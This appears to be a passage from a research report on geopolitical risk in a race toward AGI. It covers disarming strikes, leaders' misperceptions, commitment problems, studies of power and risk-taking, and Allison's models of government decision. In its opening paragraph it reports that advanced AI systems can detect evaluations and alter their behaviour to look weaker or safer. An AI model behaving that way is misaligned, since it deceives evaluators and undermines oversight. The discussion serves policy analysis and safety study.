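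Evaluations are of limited help. Like the ExploitBench scores, most test results don't reliably show what a system could do in a war, and officials may expect too much of a high score. They could also underestimate a system. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour, which could make them look weaker or safer than they are. Testers also have less time than they used to. Brundage wrote in 2025 that companies' published accounts described outside testing that lasted between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He attributes part of the change to better procedures and the rest to competition.

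A disarming attack is the most important operation to test and the hardest. Nobody can rehearse it against the real target, as Fearon argues, so planners would have to rely on simulations and on trials of separate parts. They could try a cyberweapon on a copy of the rival's software, or practise tracking their own submarines, but they still wouldn't know what the rival had changed or hidden. AI might improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell, because no real data would show whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading.

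Secret cyberattacks also make the advantage harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already penetrated its systems. Fearon sees a possible benefit, because commanders who suspect an enemy has compromised their systems will have less confidence in complicated operations and may be slower to begin them. Both effects are plausible, since a general fear of intrusion makes leaders cautious, but an intrusion they don't suspect leaves them too confident.

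### How a correct calculation can end in disaster

Take an invented example, in which a leader is deciding whether to launch a disarming strike. Success is worth 1. Failure brings retaliation and is worth −20. Waiting is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of success, the strike is worth

*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20.

This is positive only if *p* is more than 20/21, so the leader should strike only if the chance of success is above about 95 per cent.

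Suppose advisers convince the leader that a strike has a 97 per cent chance of success. Its expected value seems to be 0.37, so the leader orders it. If the true chance is 80 per cent, the expected value is −3.2. The leader compared the options correctly and gave full weight to the possible disaster, but the estimate was 17 percentage points too high.

Beliefs about waiting matter just as much. A leader who values waiting at −5, believing that the rival is about to pull ahead, will strike whenever the expected value of striking is above −5. The threshold for striking falls to a 71 per cent chance of success. This leader might correctly estimate the chance of success at 80 per cent and strike. If the rival would in fact have done no harm, the leader has again accepted an expected value of −3.2 when the value of waiting was 0.

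These cases and two in which the leader wrongly waits look like this:

| The leader believes | The truth | Choice | Expected result | Result of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% chance, waiting costs 0 | 80% chance, waiting costs 0 | Strike | −3.2 | 0 |
| 80% chance, waiting costs 5 | 80% chance, waiting costs 0 | Strike | −3.2 | 0 |
| 90% chance, waiting costs 0 | 99% chance, waiting costs 0 | Wait | 0 | 0.79 |
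| 60% chance, waiting costs 5 | 80% chance, waiting costs 5 | Wait | −5 | −3.2 |

In this case, acting on an imagined advantage is worse than missing a real one, because a failed attempt would lose much more than a successful one would gain. That would change if waiting really were ruinous.

A careful leader might try to correct for bad advice by asking how often their planners' advice is wrong. Suppose that one in ten of the strikes planners consider has a 99 per cent chance of success, and the rest have an 80 per cent chance. The planners recommend 90 per cent of the good plans, but also 20 per cent of the bad ones. Two-thirds of their recommendations are then bad plans, and a recommended strike has only about an 86 per cent chance of working. A leader who knew this would reject every recommendation. But planners learn their error rate through experience, and nobody has experience of disarming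 strikes.

The threshold also depends on how much the leader expects to lose if the attack fails. Mueller warns that poor odds won't deter an attacker who risks little by trying. If a failed cyberattack means a loss of 0.2 instead of 20, the threshold drops to about 17 per cent. If failure also carries a 5 per cent chance of escalating into the loss of 20, the threshold rises to about 54 per cent. A government considering quiet sabotage therefore has to judge how likely its rival would be to escalate, which is no easier than judging whether the attack would work.

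### Misplaced confidence and misplaced fear

Leaders may exaggerate their chance of success or the danger of waiting. The political scientist Robert Jervis described both mistakes long before the current debate about AGI. Jervis (1988) argued that leaders may think a very dangerous policy is safe, which is the mistake of a leader who exaggerates the chance of success. He also argued that, late in a conflict, leaders may decide that war is inevitable and that only striking first can limit the destruction. A leader who exaggerates the danger of waiting is close to believing this. The belief that war is inevitable is one of the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework.

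Wikisum's *Jervis*, an unsigned set of student notes on the essay, says the most dangerous combination is overestimating other states' hostility while underestimating their capabilities. The notes carry no authority, but the example supports the point, because exaggerated hostility lowers the threshold to 71 per cent and underestimating the rival's defences raises the estimate that must exceed it.

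Fear can also grow when no one is planning an attack. In Jervis's spiral model, which The Cove's *Book Review* summarises, one state builds up its forces, another takes this as a sign of aggression, and each comes to overestimate the other's hostility. This can easily happen with AI, because a data centre built for banks and hospitals can also serve an air force. Kreps, also drawing on Jervis, argues that governments assume the worst when they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

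Van Evera notes in *What Were They Thinking?* that misperception can prevent war, since an insecure state that thinks it is secure may not start a war it otherwise would. He thinks misperception more often makes war likelier, and his examples include Germany before both world wars and Japan before the second. Such examples need some care, because defeat makes any earlier confidence look foolish, even though a leader who correctly puts the chance of success at 97 per cent will still fail three times in a hundred. To show that leaders misjudged, a historian has to show that the evidence they had at the time pointed to worse odds than they believed.

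Mueller applies this reasoning to AGI, arguing that stability depends less on how close a country is to AGI, or on what AGI would do, than on what leaders believe about those things. He advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to oversell AGI's military value, but admits that the US government has little influence on this compared with companies that want to attract investment. If he is right, a company's sales pitch could raise the risk of war even if its product later proved disappointing. Rendall and colleagues worry similarly about the technology industry's lobbying, which they compare with past cases of groups with inside information exaggerating foreign threats.

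Mueller is still fairly optimistic, because leaders tend not to knowingly take large risks when they go to war. But he also attributes major wars in large part to clever leaders who had reasonably good information and decided badly. A cautious leader can still take a large risk unknowingly, by believing that the chance of success is 97 per cent when it is 80 per cent.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, leaders who recognise their own uncertainty might feel more pressure to take preventive action, or they might be less willing to take great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear. In the example, leaders have a reason to wait if they doubt the strike will work, but waiting looks riskier if they are unsure what the rival will be able to do next year.

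### Whether a faster race would make things clearer

Kreps thinks the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when governments expect something important but can't judge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate, so she concludes that a faster race could be safer. She compares the period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. She also expects AGI to help leaders by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rival governments could agree on common methods for these simulations while keeping their own systems private.

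She explicitly bases her argument on the assumptions that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of computing and similar signs. She accepts that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could put itself at a disadvantage, and that leaders might treat flawed AI forecasts as neutral truth.

Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is dangerous in itself. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. With change that fast, a government that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop their strategic ideas and military contacts, yet they set up a hotline only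 after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before any leader understands what is happening.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a government can move fast and still be open about its progress. Kreps wants both, but a government that thinks it is in a close race has good reason for secrecy. Shortening the ambiguous period helps only if it doesn't make that period much more dangerous. If the period is half as long but a disastrous mistake becomes three times as likely each year, the total risk goes up. Brundage's evidence about shorter testing suggests that competition leaves people knowing less about each new system.

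Kreps is more convincing about openness than about speed. Her nuclear comparison is also awkward for her case, because the Cuban crisis came 17 years after the first atomic bomb, so the weapon's arrival had plainly not ended the uncertainty. She hopes AGI will predict crises, but Fearon objects that nobody could check the predictions, and Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to forecast because there are so few past cases.

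### If leaders think superintelligence is science fiction

Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because it is still theoretical and nobody has experience of it. This makes a preventive attack less likely, since a government won't start a war over something it considers impossible. But it also makes losing control of AI more likely, because officials who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to slow down or pay for safety research. Rendall and colleagues see a precedent in nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

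A government that mistook a dominant AI system for ordinary software wouldn't try to conquer anyone with it, but it might still create danger by connecting the system to military networks without much thought.

Disbelief may also end suddenly. According to The Cove's summary, Jervis observed that people rarely examine their basic beliefs until a shock forces them to. Visible evidence that a rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves would be such a shock. A government that had dismissed superintelligence for years would then have to assess it in a few weeks, with no plans and few officials who understood the subject. It could end up exaggerating a real danger that it had previously ignored.

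### What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly speeches, official documents and policies. Leaders give speeches to influence people, so a speech is weak evidence of what they think. A policy that requires the government to give something up is better evidence, though it may serve several purposes.

American leaders have often talked about winning at AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States is leading China and everyone else. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, shared by key officials in the Biden administration, that China would completely upset the balance of power if it reached AGI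 first. This logic became a central reason for restricting exports of AI chips.

American policy has been less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened those restrictions and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. If leaders were sure that the first state with AGI would dominate the world, they would hardly let a rival buy the equipment to build it. They may doubt that AGI would bring such dominance, expect to stay comfortably ahead, or have given in to commercial pressure. Trump's slogan could refer to market share as easily as to military dominance. There seems to be no published study of what senior American officials privately expect from AGI.

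Chinese leaders call AI enormously important but seldom mention AGI. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders in April 2025 to be self-reliant and concentrate on applications. In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). The new five-year plan mentions AGI in less than half a sentence of its 140 pages, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*.

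Even that half-sentence may not be about AGI, because the Chinese term for it can also mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to AI for a single task. Chan prefers this weaker reading. However, the *People's Daily* article he quotes to support it describes systems that generalise as people do and solve new problems creatively, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. The passage doesn't suggest that such a system would soon start improving itself or give its owner power over other countries.

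Chan argues that China's conduct is also inconsistent with a race to AGI. A government in such a race would have bought as many H200 chips as it could, taken control of private companies' computing power and kept its best models secret. Beijing has instead limited chip imports to protect its own industry, left data centres in the hands of firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and promoted models with published weights. Johnson (2025) disagrees, arguing in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI is a top-priority project for the Party. He points to a Beijing institute for AGI research, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry.

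Chan knows about the institute, and a government can fund a laboratory without basing its national strategy on it. But his tests would detect only a crash programme. A government that wanted AGI but expected it to take twenty years might also build up its own chip industry and let companies experiment. The United States isn't racing by the chip test either, since it has been willing to sell chips that Beijing hesitated to buy.

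China's leaders have surely heard of AGI, since Xi met the founder of DeepSeek in 2025, and the founder has called AGI his company's goal. Chan thinks the leaders doubt that present methods will produce it soon, expect to catch up if the United States builds it first, and regard AI as a broadly useful technology like electricity. A government with these beliefs might be slow to notice if the United States gained a lead that China could not close.

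Xi's public tone changed in mid-2026. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports a speech on 8 July in which he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Nine days later, at a conference in Shanghai, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants international limits on AI, includes the remark. He also said that no single nation should dominate AI, as PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports. As the leader of the country in second place, he would probably say this regardless of what he believed about AGI.

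The remark about control is more informative, though specialists disagree about how much. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati calls it Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She isn't sure that he shares the worries of AI safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu observes that Chinese leaders have more reason to reassure foreign audiences now that their models are near the frontier, and says the change could be strategic or opportunistic. In January, Xi had already warned the Politburo about losing control of new technologies in general. That warning is slightly better evidence of real concern because he was addressing his own officials. However, outsiders see only official summaries of such meetings.

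Each government also has to guess what the other believes. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 meeting, a specialist described a growing sense in Beijing that the United States intends to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that claims that China is racing to build superintelligence come almost entirely from people associated with the United States. If both are right, American fears of a race could help start one, much as Jervis's spiral model would predict.

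One of Chan's indicators may already be changing. Press reports in mid-2026 suggested that China might restrict access to some of its open models, although Xi had just reaffirmed his support for publishing them. Arcesati says the motive could be concern about unsafe AI or about leaking valuable know-how. American officials would see the same restriction either way, and those who already expect a race would probably take it as proof of one.

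## Whether leaders' aims would stay the same once they held it

A government might promise, before it has a dominant AI capability, never to use one to threaten another country's survival. Even if its leaders mean it, they face a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest give two reasons why rivals might doubt the promise.

The *power shift problem* is that a government has a stronger incentive to break its promises once it gains the advantage. Its aims may be the same as before, but aggression that was too dangerous becomes fairly safe, and heavy penalties matter less. The threat of losing $100 billion might restrain a government today but hardly trouble one whose AI has multiplied its economy several times.

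The *type shift problem* is that a government's aims may change. A *type shift* can happen because new leaders take over, or because the old ones start to want more once they see they could have it. The United States went through something like this between Reagan's promise never to start a war and George W. Bush's doctrine of preventive war, though a terrorist attack had more to do with that change than any gain in power.

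Patell and Guest work out how large a risk of this kind a rival could accept. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government has become aggressive by the time it holds the advantage, *c* what a preventive war would cost the rival, and *V* what the rival would lose under domination. The rival refrains from attacking only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If a rival puts its loss from war at 30 and its loss from domination at 100, it can accept up to a 30 per cent chance of a type shift. A rival that expects domination to end its existence as a state, and puts that loss at 1,000, can accept only 3 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a shift each year adds up to about 14 per cent over three years and 34 per cent over eight, so the first rival could tolerate a short period of American dominance but not a long one.

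The formula assumes that the changed leaders would gain more from domination than they would lose by breaking the promise. A large enough penalty for breaking it would lead them to keep it too. So a rival has to consider both how likely leaders are to change and how well a commitment would bind them if they did.

### Experiments on power and risk-taking

Psychologists have tested milder versions of the saying that power corrupts. In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky reported five studies in which people who felt powerful saw risks more optimistically and took more of them. In a face-to-face negotiation, for example, those who felt more powerful revealed more about their own interests, which the other side could have exploited. A press release on Newswise acknowledged that the studies used students but claimed that the findings applied to heads of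 state.

That was a large leap, and later experiments cast more doubt on it. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested 1,632 people online. Some wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, a technique called priming that changes how powerful people feel without giving them any power. Others had a small amount of real power, dividing five lottery tickets among five strangers while an observer looked on. Everyone then rated their own appetite for risk and did two risky tasks for money. Power slightly raised people's self-rated appetite for risk but had no significant effect on either paid task.

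Khademi and colleagues suspected that people in earlier studies had behaved as they thought powerful people were supposed to. In a preliminary test with 606 participants, 44 per cent of those who did the writing task guessed that the study was about power or control, compared with 15 per cent of those in the lottery version. In a review of 399 power experiments, more than half of the manipulations used priming, so the same suspicion applies to much of the field.

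Related findings have a mixed record. An experiment with 42 participants reported that standing in a dominant pose affected people's hormones and financial risk-taking. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 participants and an experimenter who did not know which pose each had held. They did not find the effects on hormones or risk-taking, but people still said they felt more powerful. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) retested a claim that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view. A holder whose leaders had this weakness might not notice how frightening they looked. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction or none.

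Some researchers distinguish social power, which is influence over others, from personal power, which is freedom from others' influence. A dominant AI capability would give a government plenty of both. Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful replication. When another team reported weaker effects, the original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported theirs, and blamed the differences on an unreliable measure and altered instructions.

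Research described by the University of Calgary (2016) found that power increased risk-taking significantly when people expected to discuss their decision with others, and much less when they expected to keep it private. The effect also shrank when powerful people felt that others already accepted their power. Heads of government have to defend most large decisions to somebody, so by this account they should be prone to take risks to display their power. The danger would be greater from a leader whose rivals refused to recognise a real advantage than from one whose dominance everyone acknowledged, because the second would have less to prove.

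### Overconfidence, hubris and leaders' histories

Experiments on war are closer to the subject. Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in Wargames*, had people play the leaders of two fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, players predicted how well they would do compared with everyone else. They were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. McDermott, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game*, also report on 186 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. These seem to be the same people, so the two papers probably describe one experiment.

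The correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the attacks, since a competitive person may be both confident and aggressive. Hormones don't seem to explain the link. In the 2006 experiment, testosterone was related to expected success across the whole group, but not among men or women separately. A large randomised trial in men, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, found no detectable effect of testosterone on risk aversion or loss aversion.

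Overconfidence would be especially dangerous in a leader considering a disarming strike, and competition doesn't necessarily remove overconfident leaders. *Fortune Favours the Bold* uses an agent-based model of many competing states to show how overconfidence can be an advantage in war. A state that overrates itself may also seize prizes that a state with a more accurate view of its own strength would leave alone. Leaders also have reasons to cultivate overconfidence. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) begin an article on confidence and aggression with a remark by President George W. Bush: "You can't fake it. You have to believe it."

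David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson made the stronger claim that high office can damage a leader's judgement. In *Brain* in 2009, they proposed "hubris syndrome", a condition with 14 symptoms, such as contempt for advice and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A diagnosis required at least three. They suggested that the condition develops once a leader has power, gets worse the longer they hold it, and usually fades after they lose it. Their cases included George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

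If this is right, a holder's leaders would be at high risk of hubris syndrome. But the evidence is biographical. Owen and Davidson diagnosed leaders without examining them as patients, and did so after the wars and quarrels that made those leaders look hubristic. They also had no comparison group of equally powerful leaders judged by someone who didn't know how their decisions had turned out. The syndrome reasonably describes some long-serving leaders, but we can't estimate from this evidence how many leaders would develop it.

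In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, or had once been rebels. One plausible reason is that military service makes people comfortable with force unless they also see the harm it does in combat.

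This pattern at least comes from real leaders and wars. Its main weakness is that countries don't choose leaders at random, since a country that expects a war may prefer a former officer. It also compares different leaders, so it is little evidence of whether one leader changes after gaining an advantage. For a type shift, it mainly suggests that a change of leader can matter. None of the 2,500 leaders had used anything like a dominant AI capability in war, so in that respect all of them would have resembled officers who had never seen combat.

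### How far this applies to heads of government

Dividing lottery tickets for a few minutes is very little like commanding a state, so the null results can't rule out a real effect that appears only after years in office. But the experiments compare people who have some power with people who have little or none, and a president who gains a dominant AI capability already commands an army and probably nuclear weapons. Any effect of power on the president may therefore have already occurred during the rise to office.

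In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common errors as ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined to persist with a failing course after investing in it, and the way the researchers described a risk strongly affected their choices. The tasks were hypothetical, and most legislators never decide on a war, but this is better evidence than studies of students, and it doesn't support the premise that leaders weigh risk soundly.

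On balance, the evidence that power by itself makes people reckless is weak. There is better evidence that leaders share ordinary people's biases and that they differ from one another. A rival worried that a government's aims will change should probably worry more about who will be in charge than about the advantage making a sober leader reckless.

### A leader who sees the lead slipping away

The best-supported of these biases concerns losses. In *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each additional unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. In their 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of *x* at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25*x*^0.88.

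Suppose a leader values the country's lead at 100. If the government does nothing, the rival will certainly erode half of it. A strike offers an even chance of keeping the whole lead or losing all of it. To the leader, a sure loss of 50 is worth −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. An even chance of losing 100 is worth half of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −65. The leader therefore prefers to strike, although the average loss is 50 either way and someone who compared only average losses would be indifferent.

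The factor of 2.25 makes no difference because it multiplies both sides. The leader's mild preference for the gamble comes entirely from the exponent. To avoid the sure loss, the leader would accept up to about a 54 per cent chance of losing everything, while a risk-neutral leader would accept at most 50 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out people's tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, a part of the theory that can reverse the result. Suppose a failed strike brings a loss of 1,000, which is closer to nuclear retaliation. Without this overweighting, the leader would accept about a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid the sure loss of 50, compared with 5 per cent for a risk-neutral leader. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of the overweighting, the leader would accept only about 2.5 per cent. The full theory therefore predicts desperate gambles when the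 odds are moderate, and often excessive caution when a catastrophe is unlikely but vivid.

Prospect theory's original findings have held up much better than those on power. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 study's hypothetical choices about money with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94 per cent of the items replicated, though often with weaker effects. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis (2017) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from standard rational choice in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

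A serious objection is that an analyst can explain almost any decision by choosing the reference point afterwards. The leader above compares every outcome with the full lead. Another leader might remember when the country had no lead at all and count whatever remains as a gain:

| Reference point | Do nothing and keep 50 | Strike for an even chance of 100 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full lead | −70 | −65 | Strike |
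| No lead | 31 | 29 | Do nothing |

The facts are the same in both rows, and the theory gives analysts no way to tell which row a government is in. If they put attackers in the top row and cautious governments in the bottom one, the theory will fit every case but can't be used to predict what a government will do.

The objection holds for much casual use of the theory, but an analyst can commit to a reference point before the decision. Speeches and planning documents may show whether officials describe the lead as something they own or as a lucky extra. Political scientists such as Jack Levy have argued that states get used to gains faster than to losses. If so, a holder would soon regard its new lead as normal while its rival still regarded the old balance as normal, and each would see the other's preferred outcome as a loss. In Linde and Vis's study, votes seemed to shape the politicians'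 reference points more than policy did, so a leader who is losing an election may be in the top row even if the country's lead is safe.

### Commitments that could outlast changed aims

A government that can't guarantee its future aims may still be able to make them matter less. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly commitment, which differ in when the government pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill:

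| Commitment | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Continued spending on the same work |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | AI chips placed under another country's control |

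Sunk costs can be good evidence of sincerity in ordinary crises. A state that pays to mobilise its army shows that it cares about the dispute, because a state that cared less would not have paid. Patell and Guest argue that this reasoning fails when a state is trying to show restraint. In their model, a government is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, and would gain *V*<sub>D</sub>. The rival can't tell which type it faces, and unless it sees a convincing signal of restraint, it will launch a preventive war that inflicts a loss of *c* on the government.

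Let *c* be 30 and *V*<sub>D</sub> be 100. The restrained government will spend up to 30 on a signal, since that is all it saves by avoiding war. The aggressive government will spend up to 130, because it saves the same 30 and also gets its chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore match any amount the restrained one is willing to spend, so the rival can't use the spending to tell them apart. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because the government owes them whether or not it later attacks.

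The proof assumes that both kinds of government mind a preventive war equally. If the restrained government put the cost of war at 200 and the aggressive one still put it at 30, only the restrained one would be willing to send a signal costing between 130 and 200. A difference in that direction is quite plausible, since leaders who want to dominate others may well care less about casualties. But the gap would have to exceed the whole value of domination, which is hard to believe if the prize is as large as people imagine for superintelligence.

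Tied hands and reducible costs make breaking the promise unprofitable even for an aggressive government, so they can work without revealing what the government wants. In the model, they work whenever the penalty is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>. The power shift problem returns here, because the penalty has to be at least as large as the value of dominating a great power.

Reputation alone probably isn't enough to make a leader keep a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments can't do much to a state that no longer needs them. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike could make breaking it slightly harder, but would be awkward to draft. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces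 and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Escrow, in which an outside party holds something valuable, would impose a more substantial penalty. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement avoids having to decide when to return the deposit. But the chips might be worth much less than what the United States could gain by attacking, and a dominant military might be able to recover them by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same moment.

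The most ambitious commitments, which Patell and Guest call *foreclosure guarantees*, remove the option of attack. A developer might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help with an attack even when the government orders it. If such a guarantee worked, a type shift wouldn't matter, because the new leaders would have nothing to attack with.

At present nobody could give such a guarantee. Developers can't make systems refuse reliably, and anyone with the model's weights can easily undo the training. The rival would have to verify the systems it knew about and also be convinced that no secret ones existed. Ordinary scientific ability can lead to weapons, so a strict guarantee might rule out much useful research. An AI system that helps to build its successor would have to ensure that the guarantee also held for the successor. A system that nobody can alter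 is also dangerous if its designers made a mistake.

Restrictions on weapons might be easier to verify than restrictions on AI models. An "active shield" weapon would fire only in response to an attack, but its owner would have reason to fake an attack, and an enemy would have reason to hide a real one. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would only have to detect its own location. A switch could cut the power to a country's military data centres if the country strikes first, although a false alarm might then leave it defenceless. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but those locks stop officers who lack authority, while these restrictions would have to stop the president. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything of the kind today.

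### Why uncertain rivals are easier to reassure

These difficulties are worst if the rival is sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it and that American leaders will want to use it. A real government is unlikely to be sure of all three, and Patell and Guest think its doubts make reassurance much more practical. The promise only has to be believable enough to keep the expected danger below the point at which war looks better.

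In the earlier example, a rival that puts its loss from war at 30 and from domination at 1,000 could accept only a 3 per cent chance of a type shift. If it also thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get there first if it is, it could accept a 12 per cent chance. Modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, could plausibly bring the rival's estimate of that chance below 12 per cent, though not as low as 3.

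Uncertainty helps less reliably than this suggests. A rival that is unsure of American intentions may also exaggerate them, and its doubts about the technology will fade if AI keeps improving, so reassurance will get harder just as it becomes more important. Some of the measures could speed this up. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to expect such weapons.

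They also see a use for routine diplomacy, although promises are easy to make. A government that renews its assurances regularly, and after every change of leadership, gives rivals fresh evidence that its aims haven't shifted. If a new president declined to repeat them, rivals would learn of the change while they could still respond. Their response might be an urgent negotiation or the attack that the assurances were meant to prevent.

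## How agencies, companies and domestic politics shape the decision

A government consists of many thousands of people, but the first premise of the careful-leadership assumption is that the state acts as a single decision-maker. The fifth is that officials, soldiers, companies and AI systems carry out the leaders' orders. If either premise is badly wrong, a holder could damage a rival's networks without its leaders having chosen to, or fail to use an advantage they wanted to use. The rival would see only the result, and might assume that someone had planned it.

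### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison set out the standard alternative in *Essence of Decision* (1971). The book explains the Cuban missile crisis three times, each time with a different model of government. He revised the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, after tape recordings of President Kennedy's meetings had become public.

Analysts who use Model I, the rational-actor model, look for an aim that would make a government's conduct sensible. On this account, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba to make up cheaply for its shortage of missiles that could reach the United States, or perhaps to protect Cuba from invasion.

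Model II treats a government as a set of large organisations that mostly do what they have trained to do. Leaders choose among the plans these organisations have ready, and the organisations carry out the chosen plan in their usual way. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out the missile sites as they did at home and left them uncamouflaged, so American analysts recognised the pattern in aerial photographs. The crews were probably following their manual, since a planner who cared about secrecy would hardly have ordered this.

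Model III treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and influence, and none of them may have wanted that result. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards an air strike. The blockade gained support partly because of who argued for it and partly because the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile.

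Suppose an American intelligence service has used a new AI model to find a way into the network that controls a rival's air defences. The president could order an attack that would blind those defences for a few hours.

Under Model I, the president compares using the access now with saving it. An attack reveals the flaw, so the United States can probably use it only once. Waiting keeps the access for a war, though the rival may find the flaw in the meantime. A calculating president therefore waits unless the quarrel is already serious.

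Under Model II, much depends on which organisation found the flaw. A spy agency tends to keep it secret so it can go on spying, a military cyber command prepares attacks with it, and an agency that protects civilian networks wants it repaired. The United States has a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. The process was designed for flaws that people find slowly. If an AI system found thousands in a month, officials couldn't discuss them all, and most would probably stay with whichever agency had found them. An agency that keeps a flaw secret can lose control of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole its tools. Hackers then used the flaw in the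 WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals.

Under Model III, the defence secretary wants to show that the new tool works, diplomats fear retaliation, and the company that built the model worries about its foreign customers. They might settle on a small attack against a less important network. This would alert the rival and use up the access while gaining almost nothing, so all of them could think it worse than either a full attack or no attack.

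A decision from 2011 shows how hard it is to separate the models. According to the *New York Times*, officials in the Obama administration considered opening the air campaign against Libya with a cyberattack on its air defences, but decided against it. They feared setting a precedent for Russia and China, which is a Model I reason. They doubted that anyone could prepare the attack in time, which fits Model II. They also couldn't settle whether the president had to inform Congress first, a dispute over authority that belongs to Model III.

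The rules about who must approve an attack can matter more than how cautious each office is. If five offices judge independently, all five must approve, and each has a 70 per cent chance of approving, the attack goes ahead about 17 per cent of the time. If any one of them can launch it alone and each has only a 5 per cent chance of wanting to, it goes ahead about 23 per cent of the time. Bostrom and two colleagues named this second problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. AI could make it worse in government by letting a small office do what once took a large agency.

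### What Allison's critics say

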